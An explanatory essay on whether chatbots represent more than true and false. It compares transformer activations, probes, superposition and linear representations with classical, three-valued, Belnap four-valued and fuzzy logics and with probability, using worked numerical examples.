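# Do chatbots represent more than true and false? Learned neural representations compared with symbolic logic

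## What "binary" means, and how a chatbot holds information

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which is a neural network, a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A training process, rather than a person, sets these numbers, adjusting them slightly over trillions of words of text until the calculation predicts text well. Symbolic logic is a much older way to make a machine handle information. A person writes statements in a formal language, and the machine derives further statements by fixed rules. In the classical version, every statement is either true or false.

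The word "binary" can refer to bits in hardware, the truth values of logic, or yes/no answers in text, and a fact about one of these is not enough to draw conclusions about the others. Chatbots and symbolic logic programs run on the same kind of chip, which stores everything as zeros and ones. It is an understandable mistake to conclude from this that a chatbot must deal in true and false.

### Bits, truth values and yes/no answers

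A bit is a physical state with two settings, which engineers label 0 and 1. What a row of bits stands for depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the first bit gives the sign, the next eight give a power of two, and the last seven give a fraction. The pattern 0 01111101 0111101 means 1.4765625 × 2⁻², or 0.369140625, which is the closest the format can get to 0.37. Sixteen bits can therefore hold one graded number. Some formats are much coarser. The Chinese company DeepSeek keeps a large part of its model in four-bit numbers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but four bits still have sixteen possible settings.

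In logic, truth values are properties of statements and are distinct from the 1s and 0s stored in a computer's memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* defines the Principle of Bivalence as the claim that every sentence has exactly one of two truth values, True or False. Logicians often write these as 1 and 0 so that they can calculate with them. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes the smaller of the two values. But the encyclopedia calls this choice "a mere convention", and the letters t and f would serve as well.

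Two-valued logic can also handle graded quantities. A weather program can contain the statement "the chance of rain in Riga tomorrow is 0.37", which is either true or false even though the number 0.37 is neither. Binary hardware can also store the labels of a logic with more than two truth values, because two bits have four possible settings.

Then there is the answer on the screen. Ask a chatbot whether Riga is in Latvia and it prints "Yes", which is a word, and behind the word lies a probability. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a standard way to get at it. The prompt presents a statement and asks whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B), after six worked examples. The researchers ignore the printed letter and take the probabilities p_A and p_B that the model gives to each letter, then compute

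p_A / (p_A + p_B).

If A gets a probability of 0.6 and B gets 0.2, with the rest going to other continuations, the score is 0.75. A user who sees only the letter cannot tell 0.75 from 0.99. It is harder to say whether the score also measures how strongly the model holds the statement to be true, since strictly it is only a probability of printing a letter.

### One sentence through a language model

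Take the sentence "Riga is in Latvia". In a hand-written program it might appear as

located_in(Riga, Latvia) = true.

A programmer chose the relation, the two names and the value. A query finds the line and returns it. Anyone can open the file and see where the fact is stored. Deleting the line removes the fact and leaves the neighbouring lines unchanged.

A language model has no such line. It is usually a version of the Transformer, a type of network still used in recent systems such as the 40-layer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the calculation step by step. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the concrete sizes of one model, built by the Korean company Upstage.

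Suppose the model receives only "Riga is in". A small program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Solar Open 2's vocabulary has 196,608 tokens. They are built up from bytes, so the tokenizer can spell any text. A common word usually gets its own token, while a rarer name may be split into pieces. The model then looks up each token's row in a table, which is a vector (a list) of 4,096 numbers. At this point the vector for "in" is the same whatever came before it, so it contains no information about Riga.

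The vectors now pass through 48 layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at each position in a form that comes down to

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Each layer adds something to the vector and passes on the sum.

Attention moves information between positions. For the position of "in", it assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds a mixture of the vectors at those positions in those proportions. The vector at "in" can pick up information about Riga this way. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It compares the vector with thousands of learned patterns and, for each pattern, adds a learned vector in proportion to the match. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to looking things up in a memory,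 where the patterns are the keys and the added vectors are the stored values. On that reading, a match on something like "Riga, and a place should follow" would push the vector towards "Latvia". This example is simplified, because networks tend to spread one item over many numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "in" by another table and gets one score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

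p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Latvia", "Estonia" and "Europe", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities would be about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The token picked will most likely be "Latvia", and the user will see that word without its probability.

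The input and output text is discrete, and the calculation in between is mostly graded. There is some switching, as in Solar Open 2, which uses only 15 billion of its 250 billion adjustable numbers for any one token. Newer designs also complicate the picture of a single running sum. DeepSeek-V4 carries several parallel copies of the vector and mixes them between layers, and 36 of Solar Open 2's 48 layers replace ordinary attention with a running summary of fixed size. Both models still produce lists of graded numbers at every layer and position.

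The 0.867 is a probability for the next word, which depends on more than geography. "Riga is in" could continue with "the", "northern" or "trouble", and none of these would cast doubt on where the city is. The number is therefore not the model's version of "= true". If the model holds anything that corresponds to the programmer's line, it would be further inside.

### What the weights store and what a text sets going

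A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same for every user and every text. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position while it processes a text, so different texts produce different activations. Solar Open 2 computes 48 of these lists for each token, each with 4,096 numbers.

This makes "the model contains the fact that Riga is in Latvia" ambiguous. The weights may lead the model to produce "Latvia" whenever a text calls for it, even if no activation carries the fact while the model is working through a pancake recipe. Conversely, if a user writes that her cat is in the kitchen, the activations can carry that information for the length of the conversation, though no weight ever stored it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses test sets that separate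 statements a model can check by retrieving a fact from its weights, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from statements that require it to compute and hold an intermediate result, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

Models may learn to store facts and to mark statements as true at different points in training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy Transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but its activations for true and false statements separated only much later. Because this network had one layer rather than 48, the result shows a possible order of events, not necessarily the usual one.

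Training has two stages, and the difference between them matters when treating a chatbot's answers as evidence of what information it holds. The first stage produces the base model, which only predicts text. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens in this stage. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learns from example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high reward. A single model then learns to match the specialists' outputs.

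A base model continues a text with whatever is likely to come next, which can be a common error. A post-trained model tends to give the kind of answers its training rewarded. In both cases, the model's answer may not match the information in its activations.

### Reading an activation, and changing one

The thing that might go unsaid is a proposition. Philosophers use that word for several things at once, including the bearers of truth and falsity, the objects of belief and the meanings of sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) reports David Lewis's suspicion that the concept is "something of a jumble". Here it means only the content of a statement, which can be true or false. "Riga is in Latvia" and the German "Riga liegt in Lettland" express the same proposition. The two strings produce different activations, and experiments are needed to tell whether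 those activations have anything relevant in common.

Much of the research looks for a direction, which is a fixed combination of activation values along which some property varies. North-east on a map is a direction that combines north and east equally, and you can measure how many kilometres along it any town lies. In a model with 4,096 numbers per position, a direction consists of 4,096 weights, one for each number.

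To find one, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. They need labelled examples, and Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) supplied a much-used set with sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false. The probe is a weighted sum plus a constant:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

Here h is the activation, d is the number of values in it, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that true statements get high scores. With a toy activation of (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), weights (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) and b = −0.9, the score s is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 1.4. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns that into a probability of about 0.80 that the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation first and drop the constant, which gives the same kind of formula. They read the activation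 at the closing full stop because by then attention could gather information from the whole sentence.

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.9 and −0.5. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on order, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. A probe can have a perfect AUC even if its probabilities are badly off.

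A more basic limit is that a good probe shows that information can be extracted from the model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the activity they had linked to Texas and put in activity linked to California, the output became "Sacramento". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the experiment reached an intermediate step that doesn't appear in the text. They report that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

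In July 2026 the same company, Anthropic, published a larger set of such experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. A failed swap is hard to interpret, because the model may have reached its answer by another route or the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction to swap.

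Another experiment in the same work shows that reading information from a model's activations is not enough to tell which behaviours depend on it. The model received a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" could be read from its activations about equally often whatever the task. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the activations, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

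Two questions are now open. First, what kinds of value and structure do the activations carry? Do they contain anything like "true" and "false", a third status, or a degree of belief? Do they record which city is in which country, or only that some cities and countries were mentioned? Second, how could anyone know that an activation represents a particular proposition when the model's answer does not state it?

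## Classical logic and the logics that go beyond two values

Anyone looking for "true", "false" or "neither" in a list of 4,096 numbers must first know what would count as each. Logicians have worked on alternatives to the two-valued scheme for about a century. Some add truth values. Probability keeps the two truth values and adds a measure of how strongly someone believes a statement. Both approaches can produce the number 0.5, so they are easy to confuse.

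### What makes a system classically symbolic

A system is symbolic in the classical sense if it has discrete symbols, rules for combining them, meanings that depend only on the parts and their arrangement, and inferences that depend only on form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) builds such a system. It starts with an alphabet in which each character has only one role. A short list of rules then determines which strings are sentences. If A and B are sentences, so are "not A", "(A and B)", "(A or B)" and "(if A then B)".

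Moving the brackets in a formula can change whether it is true, even when its letters keep the same values. The article's example, "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", has two readings in English. In the formal language, each reading is a different formula, ((J and M) or C) or (J and (M or C)), and the article proves that there is only one way to build any given formula. If John is a bachelor, Mary is single and Joe is crazy, the first formula is true and the second is false.

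Once someone has assigned 1 (true) or 0 (false) to the simplest sentences, truth tables supply the value of every longer one:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A has the value x and B has the value y, then, as before, "not A" has the value 1 − x and "A and B" has the smaller of x and y. "A or B" has the larger of x and y, and "if A then B" has the larger of 1 − x and y. This rule for "if" only roughly matches English. It makes "if Riga is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" true, because the first part is false. Logicians call a system like this truth-functional, meaning that the values of the parts fix the value of the whole. You can work out the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B without knowing what either sentence is about.

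Inference is equally blind to subject matter. Alfred Tarski, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* reports, counted it among the main features of logical consequence that it depends on the forms of the sentences involved. Here is a short derivation:

1. Riga is in Latvia. (premise)
2. If Riga is in Latvia, then Riga is in the European Union. (premise)
3. Riga is in the European Union. (from 1 and 2)
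4. Riga is in Latvia and Riga is in the European Union. (from 1 and 3)

Step 3 uses modus ponens, the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A program can apply this rule by matching strings, without any information about Riga. The steps would be equally valid for a city that does not exist.

Two formulas help tell logics apart. In the classical truth tables, "A or not A" always has the value 1, and "A and not A" always has the value 0.

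So far each letter has stood for a whole statement. Predicate logic also represents the parts of a statement, using names, letters for properties and relations, and variables that go with "for all" and "there is". In(Riga, Latvia) and In(Latvia, Riga) contain the same symbols in a different order, and only the first is true. "Every city in Latvia is in the European Union" becomes "for all x, if x is a city and In(x, Latvia), then In(x, European Union)". Each of these sentences is still either true or false. Logicians have also combined this internal structure with graded truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes predicate logics in which a "for all" statement gets the highest value that no instance falls below. A neural network could therefore represent structured propositions with only two truth values, or give graded values to statements without representing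 their parts.

### A third truth value

Jan Łukasiewicz published the first explicit three-valued logic in 1920, with statements about the future in mind. The Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic* traces his motive to Aristotle's question whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. Łukasiewicz's own example was the statement that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. He thought that nothing yet settled whether he would be there, so the statement was possible but not necessary. He gave such statements a third value, usually written ½.

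Stephen Kleene had a different problem in 1938. Some computations never finish. If a program runs forever on the input 7, then "the program's output for 7 is even" has no result to be true or false of. Kleene used the third value for these undefined cases. His tables keep the classical formulas and simply allow ½ as an input. The table for "and" is:

| A and B | B = 0 | B = ½ | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
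| A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| A = 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

An "and" statement is false if either part is false, and an "or" statement is true if either part is true, whatever the value of the other part. If a statement has the value ½, its negation also has the value ½.

Łukasiewicz's system has the same "not" and also contains the minimum and maximum rules for "and" and "or". It differs on "if A then B", which gets the smaller of 1 and 1 − x + y, where x and y are the values of A and B. When A has the value ½, "if A then A" gets 1 in Łukasiewicz's system but only ½ in Kleene's. No formula built from letters and these connectives is true in every case in Kleene's logic, because every such formula gets ½ when all its letters have the value ½. The maximum rule also awkwardly gives ½ to "There will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't", though one of the two will surely happen.

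Dmitri Bochvar's logic, also from 1938, has tables that suit meaningless statements, and any compound with a meaningless part is meaningless too. If "blue ideas weigh seven" has the third value, then "Riga is in Spain and blue ideas weigh seven" is false under Kleene's table and meaningless under Bochvar's.

Anyone who finds a third value in a system therefore still has to work out what it means and how "and", "if-then" and "not" apply to it. Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic*, list six meanings that logicians have given it: possible, half-true, undefined, unknown, inconsistent and irrelevant. They also count fourteen ways to extend "and" to three values under a few minimal conditions, fourteen for "if-then", and three for "not".

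Even the complete tables may not settle what the middle value, ½, means. The sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. Saul Kripke used Kleene's tables for a theory on which such sentences are neither true nor false (a truth-value gap). Graham Priest used the same tables but treated such sentences as both (a truth-value glut). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on many-valued logic, the two readings differ in which arguments are valid. On the "neither" reading, only 1 counts as true, and a valid argument must preserve it. On the "both" reading, ½ also counts as true, and some classical arguments fail.

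When a sentence is neither true nor false, a theory can treat this gap as a third truth value or as the lack of one. Smith (2010), in *Many-Valued Logics*, calls a theory many-valued in the strict sense only if it has more than two truth values. A theory that has only True and False but lets some sentences have neither is many-valued in a loose sense, because it has three statuses but two values. The two descriptions could look the same to someone studying a neural network, since "no value" might still have its own pattern of activation.

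### Four values for conflicting information

Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic (1977) is for a computer that answers questions from what its users have entered, when the users may disagree. Suppose one user enters "the office is open on Fridays" (A) and also enters that "the office has a lift" (B) is false. Another user enters that A is false. A computer that reasons classically can then go through these steps:

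1. A. (from the first user)
2. Not A. (from the second user)
3. A or B. (from 1, because one true part is enough)
4. B. (from 2 and 3, because one of the two is true and it isn't A)

The computer now reports a lift, although the only user who mentioned one denied it. The same steps would prove any statement, which logicians call explosion. Michael Dunn, who developed the semantics that Belnap built on, used to explain step 4 in class by saying that p was not the true one of the pair. In an essay in Omori and Wansing's *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* (2019), Dunn recalls a student shouting, "But p was the true one – look again at your assumption," and he decided that the student was right.

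Belnap's remedy is to record two things about each statement separately: whether anyone has entered it as true, and whether anyone has entered it as false. This gives four values, which are True only, False only, Both and Neither. An "and" statement has the "true" mark if both parts have it, and the "false" mark if at least one part does:

| A and B | B = True | B = False | B = Neither | B = Both |
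|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = True | True | False | Neither | Both |
| A = False | False | False | False | False |
| A = Neither | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| A = Both | Both | False | False | Both |

The strangest entry is that joining a sentence valued Both to one valued Neither with "and" gives False. The first has a "false" mark, which is enough to mark the whole sentence false. The second has no "true" mark, so the whole sentence can't have one either. "Not" swaps the two marks, so it leaves Both and Neither unchanged.

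In the office example, A has the value Both and B has the value False. "Not A" and "A or B" each have a "true" mark, but B does not. Step 4 would infer B from the other two statements, and Belnap's logic does not allow an inference from statements marked true to one that is not. The conflict about Fridays therefore does not change the computer's answer that there is no lift. Belnap's logic does not require anyone to think that an office can be both open and closed. Dunn makes a similar disclaimer about his own version, which he intended for situations where people assert or believe contradictory things.

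### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Fuzzy logic allows every number from 0 to 1 as a truth value, where 0 is totally false and 1 is totally true. It grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on fuzzy sets, and philosophers use it mainly for vague words. Ciucci and Dubois suggest that if a man of 1.80 m is tall and a man of 1.60 m is not, "he is tall" might be half-true of a man of 1.70 m. The simplest version of fuzzy logic keeps the classical formulas, so "and" still takes the smaller value (the minimum rule).

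Other rules for "and" include multiplying the two values and Łukasiewicz's rule, which takes x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The sorites paradox, an old puzzle about small steps, shows why they are needed. A man of 1.80 m is tall, and if a man is tall, a man 2 mm shorter is tall too, so after a hundred steps a man of 1.60 m is tall. A fuzzy logician can reply that each "if" statement is only 0.99 true. With Łukasiewicz's rule, the truth value then falls from 1 to 0.99, then 0.98, and reaches 0 after a hundred steps. With the minimum rule it would never fall below 0.99, and the man of 1.60 m would still count as almost fully tall.

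Probability uses the same range of numbers for something else. A degree of belief of 0.5 in "the coin landed heads" does not mean that the coin half landed heads. The coin has landed one way, and the number expresses how strongly someone holds that it was heads. The rules are:

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

P(B given A) is the probability of B supposing that A is true, and P(A) and P(B) alone do not determine it.

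If A has the value 0.5, so does "not A". For "A and not A", the minimum rule of fuzzy logic gives min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, while probability gives 0 because A and "not A" cannot both be true. The fuzzy answer makes sense for a vague word like "tall", since people do say that a man of 1.70 m is tall and isn't. The probability answer makes sense for a coin toss, where nobody should bet on the coin having landed both heads and not heads.

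The example shows more when one puts "A and A" next to it. In this table "not" is 1 − x throughout:

| Rule for "and" | A and A | A and not A |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0 |

Every fuzzy rule gives the same answer in both columns, because a truth-functional rule uses only the input values, and these are 0.5 and 0.5 each time. Probability gives two different answers for the same inputs, and would give a third, 0.25, for two independent coins. So no table or formula that computes the value of "A and B" only from the values of A and B can reproduce probability. The contradiction alone would not distinguish probability from every fuzzy rule, since Łukasiewicz's rule also gives "A and not A" the value 0.

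Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, conclude that truth-functional degrees of truth cannot be probabilities or degrees of belief. Their example is "The sun shines at noon tomorrow and it rains at midnight". Its probability depends on how noon sunshine bears on midnight rain, as well as on how likely each is.

More information can resolve a statement's uncertainty but not its vagueness. *Borderline vs. Unknown* (Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry, 2014) illustrates this with a small table of people in which Paul is a borderline case of "tall" and George's marital status is unknown. Paul would still be borderline if someone measured him to the millimetre, whereas checking the marriage register would settle whether George is single. A statement can also be both vague and uncertain, as "George is tall" is for someone who has never seen him.

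### No truth value, or no knowledge of it

"Mary has stopped smoking" seems to presuppose that Mary used to smoke. If she never did, many philosophers would call both this sentence and "Mary hasn't stopped smoking" neither true nor false. This is a truth-value gap, and it would remain even for someone who knew everything about Mary. "George is single", by contrast, has a truth value, but the person reading the table doesn't know which. Writing ½ for both sentences would hide this difference.

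Ciucci and Dubois suggest that people are tempted to treat "unknown" as a truth value because, in ordinary speech, "it is true" is often short for "I know that it is true". They propose keeping 0 and 1 as the only truth values and describing a state of knowledge by the set of values that are still possible. "Certainly true" is then {1}, "certainly false" is {0} and "unknown" is {0, 1}. In their view, treating "unknown" as a truth value alongside "true" confuses a set with one of its members.

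The mistake gives wrong results when statements are combined. If "George is single" has the value ½, Kleene's table also gives ½ to "George is single or not single". But anybody can know that this second statement is true without checking the register. The correct method is to go through the possible cases. The "or" statement is true whether or not George is single, so its set of possible values is {1}. The same method gives {0} for "George is single and not single", and {0, 1} for "George is single and Peter is single" when nothing is known about either man. Both "and" statements combine two unknown parts, but the first is certainly false and the second is unknown, so ignorance, like probability, is not truth-functional. They share this feature because probability uses the same possible cases and adds a weight to each.

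A two-valued logic can deal with ignorance if it has a way to write "it is known that". If nobody knows whether George is single, "George is single or George is not single" is still true, but "It is known that George is single or it is known that he is not" is false. "Unknown" describes the state of knowledge and is not a third truth value. Database designers face a similar choice about missing facts. If the hand-written program with the line located_in(Riga, Latvia) has no line about Tartu, its designer can have it return "false" for anything missing (the closed-world assumption) or "unknown" (the open-world assumption), with the same stored facts.

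Belnap's Neither and Both have attracted the same criticism. *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* argues that the four-valued logic confuses truth values with information states, and *Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction* argues that ignorance and contradiction are not extra truth values and that truth-functional rules cannot process them. Heinrich Wansing and Belnap replied to the critic, Didier Dubois, and Omori and Wansing describe the dispute as being about whether the four values are epistemic or informational. Whether Neither is the right value depends largely on what the computer's answers are for. If nobody entered anything about George, Neither is right for "George is single or not single" as a record of what users entered, but wrong as advice on what to conclude about him.

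### What each option would predict inside a model

Each of these systems has consequences that one could test in a model that used it, though logicians did not design any of them as a theory of neural networks. In the table, "in between" means whatever the system allows besides plain true and false.

| System | Simple statements | Compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | Activations fall into a true group and a false group | "A and not A" is always in the false group |
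| Kleene's three values | A third group appears, and adding "not" does not move a statement out of it | False and in-between is false, but "A or not A" can be in between |
| Belnap's four values | Two marks vary separately, so conflicting sources differ from no sources | A conflict about A leaves unrelated statements alone |
| Fuzzy logic | The value changes smoothly with height, age and the like | "A and A" matches "A and not A" when A is 0.5 |
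| Probability | The value changes with evidence, and A and "not A" add up to 1 | "A and not A" is 0, while "A and A" equals A |

The column for simple statements is the weaker test. A probe trained on true and false statements gives each new statement a single score, and a middle score may come from a borderline case, an unknown fact, a contradiction between sources or a nonsensical sentence, with no way to tell which from the score alone. Graded scores are not evidence for fuzzy logic either, because such a probe produces them whatever the network is doing. To separate the cases, researchers would need to look for more than one direction in the activations or test compound statements.

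They could also change the information the model receives. If the prompt first leaves George's marital status open and then quotes the register, a value that stands for a degree of belief should move close to 0 or 1. If the prompt gives Paul's height first as "about 1.70 m" and then as "1.703 m", a value that stands for a degree of truth should hardly move.

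## How a network stores concepts as patterns of numbers

The hand-written program with the line located_in(Riga, Latvia) keeps each fact in its own place. A neural network could do something similar by reserving one unit, which is one of the numbers in its activations, for each item it represents. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and describes it as the most straightforward scheme, because the layout of the network then mirrors the layout of the knowledge. Language models mostly don't represent items this way, which affects what a search for "true", "false" or "unknown" inside one could find.

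### One unit per item, or a pattern over many

In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Here are both kinds of code for three words, with invented numbers:

| Word | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) |
| dog | (0, 1, 0) | (0.7, 0.9, 0.2) |
| truck | (0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) |

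You can measure how much two codes overlap by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results (the dot product). In the local code, any two different words overlap by 0, so the code for cat is no more like the code for dog than the code for truck. In the distributed code, cat and dog overlap by 1.37, and cat and truck by 0.34.

The overlap lets a network generalise. Suppose it learns that cats need feeding by using the pattern for "cat" as the weights of a unit that signals "needs feeding". Dogs then score 1.37 on that unit without any training on dogs, while trucks score 0.34. With the local code, both would score 0. Damage also affects the distributed code less. If the first unit fails, the local code can no longer represent cats, whereas the distributed code still separates cats from trucks, although cats and dogs become harder to tell apart.

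The same overlap has drawbacks. A network that learns that cats purr will give dogs a high score for purring until further training corrects it, an effect called interference. The network also has no single unit that represents cats. The second number, for example, is high for both animals and may have no meaning that anyone could put into words.

A distributed representation can be discrete rather than graded. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* cites the philosopher Tim van Gelder's warning that people use "distributed" in several senses, some of which fail to separate neural networks from classical symbol systems. For example, an ordinary computer stores the letter R as 01010010, a pattern over eight bits. Each bit helps encode many letters, yet R is still a discrete symbol.

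### Concepts as directions

If no single unit stands for a concept, a direction might. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, and an activation is roughly the weighted sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the hypothesis in this form:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

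Here W₁ is the direction for the first concept, x₁ is how strongly that concept is present, and so on.

Take an activation with only two numbers. Let the direction for "about a city" be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "written in French" be (−0.6, 0.8), which are at right angles. For a text with strength 3 on the first concept and 1 on the second, the activation is

3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.6).

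The dot product of (1.8, 2.6) with the city direction is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.6 = 3, and its dot product with the French direction is −0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 1. These dot products recover both strengths exactly, although neither 1.8 nor 2.6 means anything by itself.

One reason to expect networks to store concepts as directions is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so a unit there can pick out a concept in one step if it lies along a direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that only this last stage has to be linear. Working out that a text is about a city may take a complicated calculation. A plain sum has no order, so "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would add up to the same total whichever animal did the chasing, unless the network can bind each item to its position.

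The evidence that networks store concepts as directions depends heavily on the test. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that the failed concept is not one of those stored as a direction.

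Some researchers want each claim about a stored concept to name the model, layer, concept and dataset. An experiment with the board game Othello shows why. Researchers trained linear probes on a small GPT model that had learned from records of games. Probes for black versus white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" versus "your disc" were right 99% of the time at the fourth of seven layers. The first result alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a non-linear code. Likewise, someone who fails to find a direction for "true" may have picked a concept that the model divides up differently.

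### More concepts than numbers

A list of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has to deal with many more concepts than that. It could still store them by letting the directions overlap a little, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The smallest interesting case has three concepts in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

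A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. The −0.5 values come only from the 120-degree angle between the directions, whose cosine is −0.5. They don't mean that B is half absent or half false. A ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, changes the three results to 1, 0 and 0.

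Superposition gives inaccurate readings when concepts occur together. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is only 0.5. When all three concepts are present, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are. Superposition is therefore useful only for concepts that rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five concepts using only two numbers. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

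More dimensions reduce the problem. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with the 0.5 above. But small errors add up when many concepts are present, so an in-between score on a probe for "true" might come from unrelated concepts in the same text rather than from vagueness or missing information.

### Circles, spheres and onions

A direction places items on a line with two ends. This suits temperature better than days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that several models represent the seven days in order around a circle. Two of these models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, correctly answered prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" about 60% of the time. To check whether the models used the circle, the researchers replaced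 one day's position on it with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

A circle lies in a plane, so it needs two directions. Engels and colleagues still call it linear in a wider sense, because it fits into a small flat part of the activation space. The same is true of star positions, which *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) located on a sphere in seven open models. An "onion" code is not linear even in this wider sense. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes such a code in small networks of an older type that had to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest of these stored each token by the size of a vector rather than its direction, with one layer inside another. Larger ones learned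 ordinary linear codes, so the clearest exception comes from networks far smaller than any chatbot.

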